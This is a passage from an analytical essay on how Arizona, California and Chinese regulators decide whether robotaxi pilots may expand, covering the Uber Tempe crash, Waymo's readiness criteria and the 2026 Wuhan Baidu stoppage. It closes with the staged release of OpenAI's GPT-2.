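In 2021 the legislature turned most of this into law, by 59 votes to none in the House and 26 to one in the Senate. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, a company must now file, in addition to the written statement, a plan for how police should deal with its cars. ADOT can order a company to stop if either document is missing, but the statute gives it no way to refuse a company that has filed both. Cities and counties can't add their own requirements, except at airports, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*.

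In Arizona, the same two documents cover ten cars in one suburb or a thousand across all of Phoenix, so no official decides whether a pilot went well enough to expand. In California, a company has to go back to officials when it wants to remove the safety driver, start charging fares or enter a new area. Tesla has no driverless permit in California, but it could carry passengers without a driver in Arizona by filing the same paperwork as Waymo, whatever its record elsewhere.

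Some legislators have tried to tighten the rules. LegiPlex's *Arizona Senate Bill SB1466* (2025) describes a bill that would have banned paid rides in autonomous vehicles. A 2026 bill would have required companies to keep data on incidents and to show that their cars could deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists, according to LegiPlex's *Autonomous vehicles; safety; data* (2026). The legislature's published text of the statute includes neither change.

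The 2021 law also limits what ADOT can do about a dangerous car. Under the procedure in Justia's *2025 Arizona Revised Statutes* (2025), ADOT needs evidence that a car is probably "not in safe mechanical condition" and likely to endanger people, and it must first ask the company for information. If it still thinks the car is dangerous, it can give notice of a suspension or restriction. The company can avoid either by certifying that it has fixed the problem, unless ADOT finds that the certificate is untrue. A company might argue that bad software isn't a mechanical fault, although the law includes adjustments to the driving system among the possible fixes. Apart from missing documents and the separate rules for commercial vehicles, this is ADOT's only way to restrict a self-driving car on safety grounds. The state therefore bears the burden of proof from the first day, even when a company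 has no track record.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, a city next to Phoenix. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, and to rely on the safety driver instead. The driver was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

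The NTSB gave the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Its managers rarely checked the camera footage that could show whether safety drivers were paying attention. The investigators listed two other contributing factors: the pedestrian had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and ADOT's oversight of testing was insufficient.

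Officials could have found most of Uber's weaknesses, including the number of people in the car, the disabled brakes and the unwatched footage, by asking how the company would run its tests before they began. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to explain in an application how they would manage crashes and inattentive safety drivers, and that a group of experts review the answers. A review might not have prevented this death, because Uber could have promised to monitor its drivers and then not done it. The NTSB also noted that no comprehensive study had tested whether state rules make trials safer.

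Pennsylvania offers one example of a state review. Uber had been testing in Pittsburgh before the crash, when the state had no guidance on testing. Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the events in Tempe had strongly influenced it. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies that applied had to supply more documents or clarify their answers before they got one. Uber received a permit, and when it resumed testing on public roads that December, its cars carried two people and had a top speed of 25 mph.

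Arizona acted only against Uber. Eight days after the crash, Ducey directed ADOT to suspend the company's testing. Other companies could still test as Uber had, with one safety driver and without filing anything. In October 2018 Ducey ordered the creation of an institute to do research and recommend policies, but by November 2019 the state hadn't changed its testing requirements. Even the suspension would probably be harder to repeat under the 2021 law, because ADOT would first have to ask for information and give notice, and the company could avoid suspension by certifying a fix.

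### Waymo's own stages

Waymo opened its Phoenix trial to the public in stages it chose itself. In April 2017 it invited residents to apply for rides with a safety driver, in an area about twice the size of San Francisco (Waymo, 2017). On the same day it announced it was adding 500 minivans to the 100 it already had, so it committed to a much larger fleet before learning anything from the riders it was inviting. Even so, it didn't offer the public driverless rides for another three and a half years.

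By November 2017 some of Waymo's minivans were driving with nobody at the wheel, and Fortune (2017) reported that the service would eventually cover about 600 square miles. On 13 March 2018, five days before the Tempe crash, Fortune (2018) reported that Waymo's next step was to carry invited riders without a test driver. Waymo continued its trial after the crash and had more than 400 riders by June, according to Waymo (2018). But driverless rides for this group began only in the summer of 2019, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). Arizona hadn't asked Waymo to wait. The crash may have made the company more cautious, or its software may not have been ready.

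On 8 October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to existing customers of its public service, and to new ones over the following weeks. Earlier that year only 5 to 10 per cent of its rides had been driverless, according to Waymo (2020). The fleet had more than 300 minivans, but the service area was only about 50 square miles, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*. That was roughly half the area of the 2017 trial, so Waymo had narrowed the operational design domain when it removed the safety drivers.

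The invited riders had signed non-disclosure agreements and the state collected no results, so hardly anyone outside Waymo could judge whether the trial justified the launch. Waymo published its evidence later that month in *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020). Its cars had driven only 65,000 miles without a driver, but they had also driven 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019. Whenever a safety driver had taken over, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise and counted any contact, however slight. Such simulation is a good way to learn more from a small trial, but the results depend on Waymo's models of how other people would have reacted.

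The service reached downtown Phoenix and a train station serving the airport in December 2022, according to Waymo (2022). *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the service had more than 500 cars and covered 350 square miles. In June 2026 Waymo bought a vehicle proving ground in the area for $220 million, according to *Waymo buys Phoenix-area testing grounds* (Vanek, 2026).

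### How Waymo decides that it is ready

When a state sets no stages, the company's own criteria decide how fast it expands. Waymo has published more about its criteria than most. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve that the company uses before it approves new software, a new vehicle or a new area. The process runs roughly like this:

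1. Waymo specifies exactly what it wants to release, including the software, the vehicle, the roads and the number of cars.
2. Engineers list the hazards, including equipment faults and cyberattacks, and test whether the system meets a requirement for each.
3. They simulate conflicts that other road users cause and compare the system with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver.
4. They predict the crash rate at each level of severity, using real and simulated crashes and near misses, and compare it with a human benchmark.
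5. They check for problems that crash rates can miss, such as blocking traffic, breaking traffic rules or behaving badly around cyclists.
6. Waymo's internal safety committees judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
7. After the launch, Waymo compares the results with its predictions.

Waymo's method deals with several weaknesses of small pilots. It considers more than mileage, including the number of cars, so in principle a release of 1,000 cars has to pass a different review from a release of 50.

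But Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Suppose Waymo predicts one injury crash per million miles in a new city where human drivers have four. It should launch if its target is two and wait if its target is 0.5. An outsider who knows neither the target nor the prediction can't tell a strict review from a lenient one. If Waymo launches and the prediction proves right, the service will look good beside human drivers whether the review was strict or lenient. Favarò and colleagues also give no formula for adding up the twelve results, because they don't think anyone can yet combine such different risks into one number. The committees have to use their judgement, and outsiders don't see how often they refuse approval.

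Outsiders can check what happens after a launch through federal crash reports and studies such as the one by the insurers' institute. These show that Waymo's reviews have mostly worked for crashes on city streets, but less well for stranded cars. The criteria published in May 2025 included target rates for improper stops, adjusted for fleet size. Seven months later, hundreds of Waymo's cars made long stops during the San Francisco power cut. The review may not have covered a power cut on that scale, or the target may have been too loose, but nobody outside the company can tell which.

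Waymo's process could well be a real gate by the four questions for judging a pilot. It has criteria, relevant results and people who can refuse, and the company has restricted its own freeway service before. But Focal News' *Waymo Halts Freeway Robotaxi Service in Phoenix and Other Markets* (2026) reports that the November 2026 pause in Phoenix came only after California's freeway ban. A regulator in another state had prompted a restriction that Arizona officials hadn't imposed.

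Uber had the same freedom in 2018 but a much weaker safety process. The NTSB found that Uber lacked risk assessment procedures and staff with a background in safety management. Arizona applied the same rules to both companies. A state review would probably have changed little for Waymo, but it could have made Uber fix its procedures or stay off the roads.

### How much time did California's permits add?

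Waymo reached the early milestones in Phoenix years before it reached them in San Francisco, but the gap later disappeared:

| Milestone | Phoenix area | San Francisco area | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First invited riders | April 2017 | 2021 | About four years |
| Permission to charge the public for driverless rides | None needed; service opened October 2020 | August 2023 | 34 months |
| Freeway rides | November 2025 | November 2025 | None |

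The permits account for part of the 34 months. The CPUC took 241 days to decide on Waymo's application to charge for driverless rides, while the company was already offering them for free in San Francisco. That is about eight months, or a little under a quarter of the gap. The true delay could be longer, because Waymo needed other permits before it could apply, or shorter, if Waymo would have spent some of those months improving its cars anyway.

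Most of the earlier delay seems to have had other causes. By January 2019 Waymo held California's only permit for driverless testing, and its application had cited its driverless minivans in Phoenix. In November the NTSB noted that Waymo still hadn't used the permit, although by then it was carrying invited riders without a driver in Arizona. Since California already allowed it to run driverless tests, Waymo must have had its own reasons to wait, probably including San Francisco's hills and crowded streets.

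Arizona's rules may still have influenced where Waymo went first. If the company put its cars and engineers in Phoenix because it could expand there without asking permission, then California's stricter rules delayed its San Francisco service in a way that application dates don't show. But Phoenix's wide roads and dry weather would have made it a sensible place to start under any rules.

San Diego provides a cleaner comparison, because Waymo prepared to open there at the same time as in Denver and Tampa, which are outside California. *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company was about to remove its safety drivers in these three cities and Las Vegas. The CPUC approved San Diego on 14 August after a 198-day review. At the start of September, Waymo opened to the public in San Diego, Denver and Tampa together, with a few dozen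 cars and 50 to 60 square miles in each. If the review had been the main obstacle, San Diego should have opened later than the other two. Waymo would have had little reason to give up months of business in Denver and Tampa for a joint launch, though it may have done so.

Phoenix is good evidence that permits weren't the main limit on growth. Nine years after the plan for 600 square miles, Waymo covers 350 there, and Arizona never told it to go slower. Waymo's California fleet has also overtaken its Arizona fleet, with more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, according to Herger. Waymo has about one and a half cars per square mile in Phoenix, three and a half around San Francisco and seven and a half in Los Angeles. Demand probably explains much of this difference, since a car in a dense city spends less time driving empty between passengers. It's harder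 to separate the effects of cost and technology on growth, because a company that doubts its cars are ready will also hesitate to buy more of them.

California's permits may have delayed some of Waymo's recent growth there. In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in a week across five areas, three of them in California and none in Arizona (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo might have expanded in Los Angeles and the Bay Area sooner if the CPUC had decided faster, but the 198-day review could have delayed it by six and a half months at most. Waymo also expanded that week in Nashville and Orlando, where it didn't need the CPUC's approval.

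## How does China decide which robotaxi pilots expand?

Chinese city officials decide which robotaxi companies can operate and on which roads, a power that San Francisco and San Diego have asked California for without success. The cities work within a framework set by national ministries, which can also intervene. In 2026 the ministries seem to have done so more broadly than any American regulator. After about 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan, new permits were reportedly halted across China for about three months, even for companies whose cars had kept running.

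### The permit ladder

China's first national rules on road testing came out in April 2018. Three ministries replaced them in 2021 with rules that also cover *demonstration application*, in which self-driving cars carry people or goods as a trial. Under the consultation draft of the 2021 rules, provinces and cities write their own detailed versions and run the trials.

Cities have since added stages for paid service. Shanghai's draft rules on testing and demonstration, an undated revision, would have four:

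| Stage | Who can ride | What the company needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Road testing | Test staff only | Vehicle tests, a test plan, an emergency plan |
| Demonstration application | Volunteers | A report on its road tests, an assessment of its data |
| Demonstration operation | The public, for a fare | An assessment of its data, operating papers for its cars |
| Commercial operation | The public, for a fare | A car model on the industry ministry's approved list, an ordinary transport licence |

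Companies remove the safety driver in separate steps. The rules in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, let companies run each of the first three stages with or without a driver but require them to take the steps in order. In Shanghai, a company that wanted to test cars with nobody inside would first have to pass closed-course tests with the car empty and road tests with someone in the driver's seat.

On paper, Shanghai's draft comes closer to making expansion depend on pilot results than California's passenger permits, which require no particular result from a pilot. Before a company could move up a stage, a technical body working for the city would use data from the company's cars to assess the range of situations they had encountered, how safely they had driven on roads of different risk levels, and how reliably the system had worked. But the draft sets no passing score, so officials could still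 call almost any assessment good enough.

In Chongqing, a large city in the south-west, a company's cars must complete 240 hours or 1,000 km of road tests on the planned route before the company can carry passengers or goods. Rules from the Chongqing Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization also require that the cars have no traffic violations and no crashes for which they were responsible during those tests. Xinhua Silk Road reported that the draft national rules set the same distance.

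Chongqing requires 1,000 km of driving without a crash or traffic violation. California's minimum is about 80 times as far, at 50,000 miles, but it doesn't require a clean record. A car that crashed once every 1,000 km on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of covering Chongqing's distance without a crash, while American drivers have a reported crash about once every 850,000 km. The ban on traffic violations probably screens out more poor systems than the ban on crashes, because a poor system will usually break a rule long before it hits anything.

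Shanghai's draft is weaker on fleet size. In either demonstration stage, a company could add cars by filing papers and updating its own safety declaration. It could add roads the same way if they resembled those it already used. A pilot of 50 cars could therefore become a service of 1,000 without a new decision on whether the first 50 had done well.

The draft limits how many driverless cars each remote safety driver can oversee. Companies would start with one driver per car, and the city could later allow one for every three. A fleet of 800 would then need at least 267 remote drivers on duty. That would probably be enough to handle a power cut like San Francisco's, but the remote drivers couldn't help if they lost their connection to the cars.

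Shanghai's officials clearly expect robotaxis to expand. Under the draft, they could end a trial if the company let it stall without good reason, which might push a company to keep driving when it would rather wait. In January 2026 they published an action plan with targets for 2027, including more than 6 million passenger trips in level 4 vehicles and 2,000 square kilometres open to self-driving. Having published these targets, they will find it awkward to act on a disappointing assessment, as English ministers did after backing a policy before its trial had finished.

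### Beijing changes one thing at a time

Beijing set up a self-driving zone in September 2020 in Yizhuang, an industrial district in the south-east of the city. In November 2021 it allowed Baidu and Pony.ai, another Chinese robotaxi company, to charge fares there. They had to keep safety drivers in the cars, stay within 60 square kilometres and use no more than 100 cars between them.

In April 2022 the safety driver could move to the front passenger seat. By March 2023 the companies could carry passengers with no staff in the car, and that July the city let them charge for those rides too. The zone had grown to about 600 square kilometres by 2024, ten times the area of the first paid service.

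Beijing took 20 months to go from the first paid rides to paid rides without a safety driver. Its officials mostly changed one condition at a time, which makes a pilot more informative. If stalled cars had become more common in the spring of 2022, for example, officials would naturally have suspected the empty driver's seat. If the city had also doubled the area and the fleet that month, nobody could have told which change was responsible.

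The cap of 100 cars was also a real limit, and California's commissioners imposed no such limit in August 2023. But a city that had decided in 2020 to expand the pilot might have taken the same steps to get residents and traffic police used to the cars.

### A national pilot with stopping rules

City permits cover trials, but a carmaker also needs national approval before it can sell a model with level 3 or 4 automated driving. Four ministries began a separate pilot for such models in November 2023. Under the pilot's guide (2023), a model must pass tests in simulation, on a closed course and on public roads within a limited area. The company can't change the self-driving hardware or software during the tests. Once the cars are in use, a safety driver must sit in the driver's seat, so a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel wouldn't meet this requirement.

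The guide contains the sort of numbers that California's rules lack:

- Traffic police can refer a car to city officials if its driving system has caused three violations worth at least three penalty points each, or two crashes for which the car was at least equally to blame.
- If the officials investigate and find a hazard, they must have the company switch off that version of the system in every car of the same model.
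- A model must leave the pilot if its driving system causes a crash that kills one person or seriously injures three, and the car is mainly to blame.

Within two hours of a crash, companies must also upload video covering at least the 15 seconds before it and the five seconds after. A company that withholds required information without a good reason is held responsible for the crash. This rule would have given Cruise a strong reason to point out to regulators in 2023 that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

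These rules are blunt because they count events regardless of how far the cars have driven. Ten thousand cars driving 50 miles a day would cover 92 million miles in about six months, and average American drivers would cause roughly one death over that distance. A large fleet as safe as human drivers could therefore be forced out fairly quickly, although the rule counts only deaths for which the system is mainly to blame. Still, a company knows in advance what would end its pilot and can't argue afterwards about what counts as failure.

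So far these rules have applied to very few cars. China gave conditional approval to two level 3 models in 2025 (Cheng, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*). The robotaxis that already carry the public have expanded mainly under the looser city permits.

### From point to surface

Local trials have shaped Chinese policy for decades. *From Local Experiments to National Policy* (Sebastian Heilmann, 2008) describes how this works. A local government tries a new policy, often with quiet support from someone higher up. If senior leaders like the results, they promote it as a model and send officials from elsewhere to see it. More places then copy it, and national rules come last. Party officials call this moving "from point to surface", and Heilmann traced the method back to land reform in areas the Communist Party controlled before 1949.

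In his account, leaders used these trials to find out what was workable and to win over doubters, and they chose which results to promote according to their priorities at the time. The trials could still change policy a great deal, because local officials often tried things that national rules didn't yet allow.

China's 2018 rules for self-driving cars covered only testing, but cities soon went further. According to the ministries' explanatory note on the 2021 rules, Guangzhou and Changsha allowed tests with an empty driver's seat, and nine places, including Beijing, Shanghai and Wuhan, tried carrying passengers or goods. The ministries asked local governments for reports in June 2019 and began revising the rules that November. As evidence of progress since 2018, they cited 2,000 km of open roads, 400 test licences and 2 million km of driving. These figures show that companies were using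 the rules, but they don't measure how safely the cars drove.

Under Shenzhen's draft rules on testing and demonstration, the city would open its roads "from point to surface", almost the same phrase that Heilmann studied. It would move to more complex roads over time, and its districts would recognise one another's results.

*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) examines how well ministries learn from this system, using records of more than 600 policy experiments that central ministries had started since 1980. To learn how a policy will work nationwide, a ministry should test it in places that resemble the country as a whole. But in over 80 per cent of the experiments, the trial sites were more economically developed than the average place.

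Local officials also put extra money and effort into the trials, because a successful one could help their careers. Other places didn't match that effort when the policy spread, so the trials made policies look better than they turned out to be. The central government only partly corrected for this. A policy was also more likely to go national if its trial sites happened to get a windfall from land sales, which had nothing to do with whether the policy worked.

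Many of the experiments Wang and Yang studied never became national policy, so Chinese trials are more than a formality before expansion. But the study found that the results ministers acted on were too favourable.

Some of this probably applies to robotaxis. The early sites included Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, four of China's richest cities, with good roads and officials keen to attract technology companies. A district can also give a pilot help that would be hard to provide for a larger fleet. If it assigned 20 people to clear stalled cars for a fleet of 50, and they got to each one within five minutes, the same service for 1,000 cars would take 400 people. A city that copied the pilot without paying for those workers would see much longer blockages. Under Shanghai's draft, officials could simplify the application of a company that already had permission elsewhere, so a flattering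 result in one city could make the next approval easier.

But robotaxis differ from most of the policies that Wang and Yang studied. The same software can drive in every city, whereas a tax or subsidy depends on the officials who run it. A crash or a blocked ring road is harder to hide than weak economic results. The main risk is therefore that a city will test the cars in unusually easy conditions before they are sent somewhere harder, rather than that it will invent a good driving record.

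### Wuhan's early warnings

Wuhan, an industrial city of more than 10 million people in central China, expanded much faster than Beijing. Baidu's driverless fleet there grew from five cars to 300 in a year. By late 2024 it had more than 1,000, according to an automated summary of Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, came to cover 3,000 square kilometres of the city, five times the area of Beijing's zone in 2024. Each car averaged up to 20 trips a day at its peak, and Baidu was making a profit on each one, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

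Apollo Go had already had smaller problems. In July 2024 one of its cars had a minor collision with a pedestrian who was crossing against a red light. That month several cars also stopped in the street and held up traffic, and in August a mapping fault interrupted the service.

Regulators did slow the industry down that year, but mainly because of protests in Wuhan, where residents feared that taxi drivers would lose their jobs. To calm them, regulators stopped approving new permits in late 2024 and didn't resume until early 2025, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report. So public anger over a large local service had already delayed expansion elsewhere once before the stoppage.

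### The night of 31 March

At 8.57 pm on 31 March 2026, Wuhan's police began getting calls about Apollo Go cars blocking the roads. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) puts the number at 80 to 100 and reports that many were on the city's main ring roads, where several drivers couldn't avoid rear-ending other vehicles. The police reported no injuries.

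The passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into fast traffic. Local media reported that some spent nearly two hours in the cars. According to Ifeng, the emergency buttons and back-seat phones were no real help to stuck passengers, and traffic police had to get them out. Another passenger, though, reached a customer service agent by pressing the button after waiting ten minutes for staff who, according to the car's screen, would arrive in five. The agent blamed a network fault and suggested getting out.

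Shanghai's draft rules would give a company two hours to send someone to a driverless car that broke down during testing or demonstration application. That may be reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but it is much too long for dozens of cars on a ring road at night.

The police blamed a "system failure" without explaining what had failed. Ifeng reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, a response engineers call a minimal risk strategy. The passenger's account of a network fault fits that explanation. But neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

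If Ifeng is right, a fleet of 50 cars might have revealed the flaw just as well as a fleet of 1,000. Engineers can cut the connection to a single car on a test track and watch what it does. They could also have learned from San Francisco's power cut three months earlier. It isn't clear why about 100 cars stopped and the rest of the fleet apparently didn't. Outsiders couldn't judge whether a repair had worked unless Baidu explained this.

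### A freeze that nobody announced

Baidu stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan the next day. On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau told reporters that the city was investigating and would publish its findings and what the company had done to fix the problem.

The national response came on 14 April, when three ministries met local authorities. The ministries ordered nationwide self-inspections and asked for stronger supervision and emergency planning, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). They also planned a system for rating the maturity and safety of self-driving technology at national, local and company levels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Ministry of Public Security* (2026).

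Xinhua's report didn't mention a freeze on permits. Bloomberg reported the freeze two weeks later, citing people who weren't authorised to speak. They said level 4 companies couldn't add cars to their fleets, start new test projects or enter new cities. Reuters couldn't immediately verify this and the ministries didn't answer its questions, according to its report in The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. Bloomberg's account is probably right, because it later reported the end of the freeze in similar detail and companies announced new permits at about that time. But there was no public order that companies could challenge or residents could read.

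If Bloomberg's sources were right, the freeze closed the gap in Shanghai's draft by stopping companies from adding cars to their existing fleets. It also applied to companies that had done nothing wrong. That made sense if other fleets depended on a remote connection in the same way, because waiting to find out would have risked more mass stoppages.

Baidu's service in Wuhan was suspended, but existing services elsewhere continued. Pony.ai told Bloomberg that its cars in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen were operating normally, and that it was still preparing to enter Changsha and Hangzhou. After the failure in Wuhan, the freeze delayed the rest of the industry's expansion in other cities. This limited how much the risk could grow, but didn't reduce the risk on roads where robotaxis were already driving.

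The delay was fairly short. A company planning to add 1,000 cars evenly over a year would have fallen about 250 behind in three months and could have caught up later.

Some local governments also prepared for further expansion before the industry-wide safety review finished in late June. On 6 May, Chongqing's officials issued trial rules for testing on motorways, partly to speed up commercial use. According to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026), Shenzhen revised its law on self-driving cars on 25 May, with effect from 1 July. Bloomberg reported that Shenzhen lowered the barriers to entry and was exploring opening the whole city to robotaxis. Shenzhen had therefore chosen its direction before the review's results were in. A very bad review might still have changed its plans, but nobody outside the government knows what the review found.

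### The return

Cities began issuing permits again in July, one at a time. One of the first went to Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company, which announced on 21 July that it could test robotaxis in Shenzhen (Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026)). The permit did not cover commercial service, and each city still had to do its own safety evaluation before allowing new trials, according to Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026). Six days later, the ride-hailing company CaoCao began testing without a safety driver in one district of Hangzhou (Gasgoo's *CaoCao Mobility Officially Launches Driverless Robotaxi Testing* (2026)). It dispatched cars between fixed stations on a small scale.

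The cities responsible for the evaluation know their own roads, but they may be biased because they have courted these companies and set targets for growth. Wang and Yang's findings suggest that the ministries should be wary of what these cities report about their own trials.

Baidu returned to Wuhan more slowly. Residents saw its cars on the road from early July, some with safety drivers, although Ifeng reported on 9 July that most were still in car parks under covers. In August people could book rides again in outer districts. FintecDaily reports that users in the city's economic development zone got cars easily, but those in Caidian, on the western outskirts, waited a long time and often found none. The busy centre remained closed to the service.

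This was a sensible way to restart, because a stationary car does less harm on a quiet suburban road. It also made the return a new pilot. But when the cars came back, Wuhan hadn't published the official account it had promised of the cause and the repairs, so residents couldn't tell whether Baidu had fixed the fault or the city had moved the cars to places where it would do less harm.

On 18 August, Baidu updated the risk notice in its app. Passengers now accept that the technology is still being tested, and that network failures, power cuts and hacking are known risks. According to FintecDaily, booking a ride counts as accepting these risks voluntarily. Other drivers, who can get stuck behind a stalled robotaxi, have not agreed to them.

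### Was it a stronger check than California's?

The authorities responded in almost opposite ways to the two mass stoppages, which happened just over three months apart. Waymo resumed service the next day and eventually published an account of the stops. Baidu lost its whole Wuhan service for about four months and its competitors lost the chance to expand, but the public got almost no information.

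China's response was much better at preventing a quick repeat. A company would also have struggled to resist it, since the ministries could act through every city at once without first proving a case against anyone. California's approach made it easier to learn from the failure, because engineers in other cities could read Waymo's account and check their own systems for the same weakness. Baidu's rivals had to rely on press reports or whatever officials told them in private.

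The secrecy also makes it hard to know why the freeze ended. The review may have found that the problem was confined to Baidu, or companies may have shown that their cars could handle a lost connection. Or the government may have decided that three months was the longest it could pause in its race with the United States. Bloomberg read the restart as a sign that advanced technology was again among the government's top priorities. Each explanation would lead us to expect something very different after the next failure, but the permits issued since July are consistent with all of them.

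The freeze is therefore strong evidence that Chinese regulators are able and willing to halt expansion, but weak evidence that they base the decision to restart on safety results. The earlier freeze, over taxi drivers' jobs, suggests that they respond to public anger as well as danger, and the Wuhan stoppage caused both.

A much smaller trial came closer to what a pilot is supposed to do, because it stopped after serious failures and before it had grown into a fleet like Wuhan's. Hello, a Chinese company best known for shared bicycles, began a robotaxi trial in Zhuzhou, a city in Hunan province, in August 2025. In November one of its cars failed to stop immediately after a collision, and in December a car trapped a pedestrian underneath it. The trial then stopped, and a city hotline later said there was no date for it to resume, according to FintecDaily. It is unclear whether the city or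 the company stopped the trial.

### Guangzhou and the new rules

Expansion had resumed by the autumn. In late October XPENG, a Chinese electric-car maker, announced that it had a permit to run robotaxis throughout Guangzhou, a city of nearly 19 million people. The permit lets it carry paying passengers and is widely seen as the last major test before full commercial approval, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

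XPENG will begin with passengers who have an invitation code and enlarge the service area gradually (Monika, 2026, *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*). These early limits come from the company rather than the permit, much as Waymo's do in California. XPENG plans to collect data on how busy the cars are, how efficiently it dispatches them and what the service costs, and to use the results to refine the cars and its business model. Those measures are good for judging whether robotaxis can make money, but they wouldn't show whether the cars block fire engines or stop when they lose their connection, which Guangzhou's officials need to know before they grant the final approval.

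The industry is also much larger than when the ministries reviewed it in 2019. China has issued more than 20,000 test licences and opened 57,000 km of roads, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues more than 20,000 intelligent connected vehicle test licenses*. The article gives these as figures for 2026, though they look more like running totals. A national freeze would now affect far more companies, investors and local governments than in 2019, all with reasons to want it lifted.

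The most useful change since the Wuhan stoppage may be China's first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and 4 driving, which the industry ministry published in August. Companies will need a system for managing safety throughout a car's life, and they must test in simulation, on closed courses and on real roads before deployment. Ifeng reports that the version completed in June also required cars to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote help by themselves. That requirement addresses what seems to have gone wrong in Wuhan, although the ministry had been consulting on the standard since February, before the stoppage.

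An inspector can also check this condition without waiting for a large pilot, by disconnecting a car and seeing whether it gets out of the way. A separate draft of the road traffic law, which legislators first considered on 25 August, would hold the manufacturer responsible for traffic violations that occur while the system is driving. A manufacturer that argued its system wasn't the cause would have to prove it. The safety standard takes effect on 1 July, which gives XPENG about eight months to expand in Guangzhou before then.

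## Did early staged AI releases ever end in a refusal to release?

No well-documented staged AI release between 2019 and 2025 ended in an outright refusal because of what the early stage had shown. The closest case is Voice Engine, an OpenAI system for copying voices, which never had a general release. Companies that staged their releases during those years mostly decided for themselves whether to release more widely, unlike Baidu, which needed officials' permission to return to Wuhan's streets. OpenAI set the pattern with GPT-2, a text generator it first withheld and then released in full nine months later.

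### GPT-2's four sizes

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in a large collection of internet text, and the model could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. In February 2019, the company announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it wouldn't release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications", and released a much smaller version instead. The digital rights group EFF thought the debate was important but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

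The plan to release the model in stages came later. OpenAI revised its position in May, as MIT Technology Review recounts, and then released larger and larger versions. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Researchers at Cornell University also asked people to rate how credible the text from three of the versions was:

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
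|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

Three other research groups studied whether extremists could use GPT-2, what biases it had, and how easily software could detect its output. In August OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan. OpenAI was therefore willing to consider stopping the release, but it didn't say how bad a finding would have to be.

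Some of the findings were fairly bad. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had written in August that a detector would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate to be useful in practice, but the one it released in November caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text. If 10,000 of a website's million posts were machine-written, a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time on both human and machine text would catch 9,500 of the fakes but also flag 49,500 posts by people.

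OpenAI released the full model anyway. It said that the small rise in credibility from 6.72 to 6.91 made it "more inclined" to do so, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The credibility argument is reasonable, since a propagandist could already use the August version, but it compares each model only with the one before. Ten releases that each added 0.2 points would add two points in total, though none would look like a large step. The lack of known misuse is weak evidence, because OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. If it had a one in ten chance of noticing each propaganda campaign, there would be a 59 per cent chance that it missed five out of five.

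A large, public propaganda campaign using the August model would probably have stopped the release, or at least delayed it. Short of that, it's hard to say what would have. GPT-2's staged release produced relevant results, and there were people who could refuse to release the model, but no one had set a criterion for refusal beforehand. The results didn't visibly change the plan.

### After the weights are out

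A model's *weights* are the file of learned parameters that a computer needs to run it. Once OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights, it could no longer limit who used the model or for what. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sets out six ways to release a system, from the most closed to the most open:

1. Fully closed: only the developer can use it.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases it in steps, with time between them to study the risks.
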